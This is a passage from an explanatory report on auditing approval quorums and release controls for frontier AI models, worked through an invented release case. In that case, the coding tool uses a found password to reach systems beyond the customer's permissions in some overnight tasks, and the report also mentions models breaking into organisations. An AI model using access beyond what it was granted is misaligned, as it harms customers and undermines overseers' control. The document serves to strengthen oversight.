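The company then sends each of the five approvers the full results separately, along with a different task. A joint briefing would take only one afternoon, but all five would start from the same slides. The testing organisation gets the model first and receives the company's report only after finishing its own tests. The government institute examines how the coding tool uses a customer's permissions. Neither outsider holds shares in the company, a condition that Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also sets.

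On day −3, before the approvers discuss the release, each sends an auditor a provisional vote with reasons. This is slower than starting with the discussion, but it lets people see later whose mind the discussion changed. Three would approve. The head of safety would refuse because she doubts the company's score on a cyberattack test, and the institute would refuse because nobody has run the coding tool for longer than two hours. METR (2026) set a real precedent for keeping first judgements when it reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report. It published both its original review and an updated one, and recommended that readers refer to the original.

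The approvers talk the next day. The company may correct factual errors but may not argue for a verdict. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar rule for audits. The testing organisation shows that it got almost the same cyberattack score by a different method, so the head of safety changes her vote and writes down why. The institute still refuses to approve the release and begins an overnight test that will take about a week.

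By day 0 the company has four approvals. It can start the wait now or hold the vote until the institute finishes its test. It starts now, because it can then release the model on day 14 instead of day 20 if the test finds nothing, and an approver can withdraw approval if it finds a fault. Holding the vote would be safer, since people are often reluctant to reverse a decision they have made.

### A flaw, a patch and a customer

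On day 6 the institute reports its results. In 9 of 60 overnight tasks, the coding tool used a password it found in a file to enter a system outside the customer's permissions. A long task produces more text than the model can process at once, so the model works from a summary of its earlier steps, and that summary sometimes left out the customer's limits. The testing organisation withdraws its approval, leaving three, and the launch stops.

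The company could limit tasks to two hours. That change to the settings would need new approvals but little new testing, and it might save the launch date. The company retrains the model instead, because overnight work is the feature most customers want to pay for. By day 9 the patched model passes all 60 of the institute's tasks, and the chief executive asks to keep counting the time-lock from its original start date.

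Under the company's rule, a changed model needs four new approvals and another 14 days. If four approvers agree that a repair is narrow, the wait falls to five days, which would again allow a launch on day 14. The three insiders agree. The testing organisation refuses because the company trained the model on tasks much like the institute's, so passing the institute's tasks is weak evidence. It also objects that the retraining may have changed other behaviour. The institute is busy writing new tasks and doesn't answer. The request fails with three approvals, and the full wait applies. If the institute had agreed, the request would have passed despite the testing organisation's refusal.

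The approvers also have to decide how many new tasks are enough. If the patched model still broke its limits in 5% of tasks, it would pass 60 in a row about 5% of the time (0.95^60). To be equally confident that the rate is below 1%, testers need about 300 clean runs. The approvers ask for 300, which takes more computing but little extra time because testers can run the tasks in parallel.

On day 10 a firm that maintains hospital software asks for early access to find and fix flaws before attackers do. The emergency path can't cover a new model, but the rule allows a trial for named users with four approvals and a three-day wait, because the company can close their accounts. The approvers choose the original checkpoint with the coding tool switched off, rather than giving the firm the patched model or making it wait for the general release. Testers have studied the original for weeks, and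 its known flaw arises only in the tool. The head of security refuses because the firm's engineers log in with passwords alone. The other four approve on day 11, on condition that the engineers use physical security keys, and access starts on day 14.

The new tests finish on day 16 without a breach. All five approve, and the model goes out 16 days late, on day 30. The testing organisation's refusal delayed an apparently sound model, but refusing was reasonable on day 9, when the only evidence for the patch came from tasks the company had already seen.

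### What an auditor would check

An auditor who examines this release a few months later would start with the votes.

| Approver (invented case) | First judgement, day −3 | Vote, day 0 | Treat patch as narrow, day 9 | Hospital firm's access, day 11 | Patched model, day 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Head of safety | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Head of security | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
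| Testing organisation | Yes | Yes, withdrawn on day 6 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Government institute | No | No | No answer | Yes | Yes |

The record suggests that at least four of the five were willing to refuse. It doesn't show whether the servers would have blocked the model on day 14 if the chief executive had ordered the launch anyway.

To auditors, a "control" is a step meant to prevent or catch a mistake. They distinguish its design, its implementation and its operating effectiveness. The design is sound if the rule would work if everyone followed it. Implementation means the company has put the rule into practice, for example by building the software that counts approvals. Operating effectiveness means the control works in daily use. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), from GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, also covers designing, implementing and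 operating controls.

A 4-of-5 rule can fail in its design, implementation or operation. The design is faulty if the chief executive can replace an approver without cancelling that approver's pending vote. The rule is only partly implemented if the public servers check approvals but the servers for trial customers don't. And it isn't operating effectively if every server checks but the approvers sign without reading. An article on Mondaq, a legal news site, makes this last point about human review of AI in general, noting that an approval record may show that someone approved but not what information she had or whether she made her own assessment.

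*AS 2201*, a Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for auditors of US listed companies, ranks four ways of testing a control by the strength of the evidence they give. The weakest is asking staff, which is never enough by itself. Watching them work is stronger, then reading the records, and performing the control again is strongest. At the AI company, the auditor could do this by submitting a model with three valid approvals to a test server and seeing whether the server refuses to load it. She should then repeat the test with four approvals on day 13 of the wait.

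The standard also recommends following one transaction through the whole process, using the same documents and software as the staff. In the invented release, the auditor would trace the patched model from the request to the version that customers use. She might discover that the company never told the testing organisation about a last-minute change to the misuse filter, an omission that the table of votes would not show.

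Two of the PCAOB's principles suit an approval quorum well. The seriousness of a weakness depends on the harm it could have caused, so releasing a model with only three approvals still counts against the company even if no harm followed. An auditor also needs less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it works. But the standard allows a control to count as effective despite an occasional lapse, which is reasonable for expense claims but much too lenient for publishing model weights, where a single lapse cannot be undone.

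The auditor should not be one of the approvers, because she would be judging her own votes. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) finds that evaluation organisations such as METR understand frontier AI but have no experience of compliance reviews, while large accounting firms have that experience but lack the AI expertise. A joint team could cover both, though with higher setup costs and less clarity about who is responsible for a mistake. The paper also warns that staff may hold back information or move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no record. Private interviews can help, as can checking what staff report against the server logs.

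### Reading the numbers

An auditor can collect six simple measures over a year or two, but each has an innocent and a worrying explanation.

| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests refused or sent back | Whether approvers ever say no | Whether a rate of zero comes from good preparation or a rubber stamp |
| Hours each approver spent | That a review was too short to cover the evidence | Whether a long review was a good one |
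| How often first judgements differed | Whether approvers form their own views | Whether they share a blind spot |
| Changes made after approval | Whether customers are using the approved version | Whether they use it for the approved purpose |
| Uses of the emergency path | Whether ordinary releases are passing as urgent | Whether staff bypass the path altogether |
| Deployments found without approval | That somebody got around the rule | How many the auditor missed |

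The refusal rate is the easiest measure to misread because major releases are rare. With the illustrative error rates used earlier, and 10% of submitted systems unsafe, a 4-of-5 rule refuses about 17% of requests. Approvers working exactly as intended would still have a 22% chance of refusing none of the eight requests in a year. After 24 requests the chance is only 1%, so a record with no refusals starts to look suspicious. But if the company prepares well enough that only 1% of the systems it submits are unsafe, a working quorum still has a 10% chance of refusing none of the 24. Also counting the requests that approvers sent back for more tests gives the auditor more data.

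Review hours are most useful for catching extremes. In 1996 GAO reported that some boards that review medical experiments spent only one or two minutes on each review. But if the company starts rewarding long hours, people will record them.

If approvers agree before discussion more often than independent approvers would, their errors may be correlated. In the same illustration, five independent approvers would all give the same first judgement about 56% of the time. If an auditor finds unanimous first judgements in 19 of 20 cases, she should ask whether the approvers rely on the same report. The approvers may also be more accurate than the illustration assumes, or the cases may have been easy.

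Comparing hashes will catch a change to the model but not a change in how it is used. Erpenbach, in a post for the Oxford Business Blog, describes how a system meant to summarise documents may end up ranking or screening them. The company's records would still be accurate, even though the approvers had never considered that use. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically once these no longer hold. Approvals could work the same way, lapsing, for instance, if more than a tenth of customers started using the model for medical advice.

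The auditor looks for unapproved deployments by comparing the list of approvals with the models that are running, including those that only staff use. A count of zero is reliable only if the search was thorough. Anthropic announced in July 2026 that its models had broken into three organisations, and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* notes that staff established this by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. An auditor who had sampled a few hundred runs would very probably have found nothing.

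### Deliberately flawed applications

An auditor can learn much more about a quorum that never refuses by sending it a flawed application. Approvers who sign without checking will pass it, while those who have never refused because every request was well prepared should stop it. Airport security services test checkpoints in the same way, by sending testers through with a dummy weapon.

GAO used a fictitious application to test medical review boards, which must approve experiments on people. Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, told Congress that investigators invented a company, a researcher and a surgical healing device, then submitted the device to three independent boards. Two boards asked for so much more information that the investigators gave up. One of the two noticed that the application mentioned animal tests and asked for the results. A member of one of these two boards called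 the device the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third board asked only for minor edits and approved the experiment unanimously, describing the device as "probably very safe".

The board that approved accepted a false claim that the Food and Drug Administration had already cleared the device, though it could have checked the claim in a public database. None of the three boards, including the two that did not approve, questioned the researcher's forged medical licence. The test can't show how common such failures are, because GAO tried only three boards and chose them for their light paperwork.

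GAO also set up a fake review board with no medical expertise and advertised "Fast Approval!" One real company sent the board a protocol involving invasive surgery, and five others made inquiries. The result supports having someone other than the developer choose the external approvers.

An AI company could build a similar test from its own past mistakes. If the auditor removed the overnight results, the original checkpoint in the invented release would make a good test for new approvers. A careful approver would ask why nobody had tested the coding tool for longer than two hours, as the institute did. A second application could falsely claim that the institute had already cleared the model, and the auditor could see whether anyone phoned to check.

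A few such tests can expose a quorum that approves almost everything, but they can't prove that a quorum rarely makes mistakes. If approvers correctly refuse five flawed applications out of five, their true rate of false approval could still be as high as about 45%, because a quorum with that rate would refuse all five about 5% of the time. Recording each approver's first judgement gives the auditor 25 results instead of five, though these are not fully independent. She should also include applications with no known fault, so that approvers who expect a trap can't do well by refusing everything.

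Approvers need to agree to the test's rules beforehand. Applied Clinical Trials' *Coast IRB Tells Congressional Committee Sting Operation Was Illegal and Harmful* reports the complaint from Coast, the review board that GAO fooled. Coast had asked for proof that the researcher was licensed, and GAO had forged a Virginia licence. Coast soon announced that it would close, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*. So few organisations can evaluate frontier models that losing one after a single failed test could leave the quorum weaker than before. A first failure should lead to retraining and another test, unless it reveals dishonesty.

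Under the agreement, approvers could know that they will get one or two planted applications a year, but not when. Only the auditor and one director would know which applications were planted. The PCAOB likewise wants auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that companies can't predict them. The servers would refuse to load a planted model however the vote went. Most tests should use small updates, because a planted request for a full release would take up weeks of scarce testing time.

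### Practice emergencies

A run-through of incident response can test whether anyone can stop a model on a Saturday night, which flawed applications can't. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* includes such run-throughs among the tests a reviewer could carry out on a company's live systems. In the invented case, the auditor could announce without warning that attackers are getting past the misuse filter, then time the company's response.

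The auditor should time the whole response, starting from the alarm, because people may be the slowest part. In OpenAI's DNS incident, the training run continued long after the monitor had raised the alarm. A drill that started when somebody pressed the stop button would have missed nearly all of that delay. The auditor should also record how many approvers and deputies answer within an hour. Earlier calculations assumed that each had a 60% chance of doing so, and a few drills would show whether that was far too optimistic.

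The company can do most of the practice on a copy of the service that no customers use. But practising on a copy may miss problems, such as a hospital's software that stops working when the model does. So once a year the company could warn its customers and switch the real service to an earlier approved version for a few minutes at a quiet time. It should also practise restarting, to confirm that two people can keep a model off but can't turn it back on.

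The auditor can combine the two kinds of test by staging a false emergency. The product manager, who knows it is a test, phones the approvers late on a Friday and asks them to use the emergency path because a rival will launch on Monday. The rule excludes that reason, so all of them should refuse. If three sign, the approvers are not applying the company's definition of an emergency.
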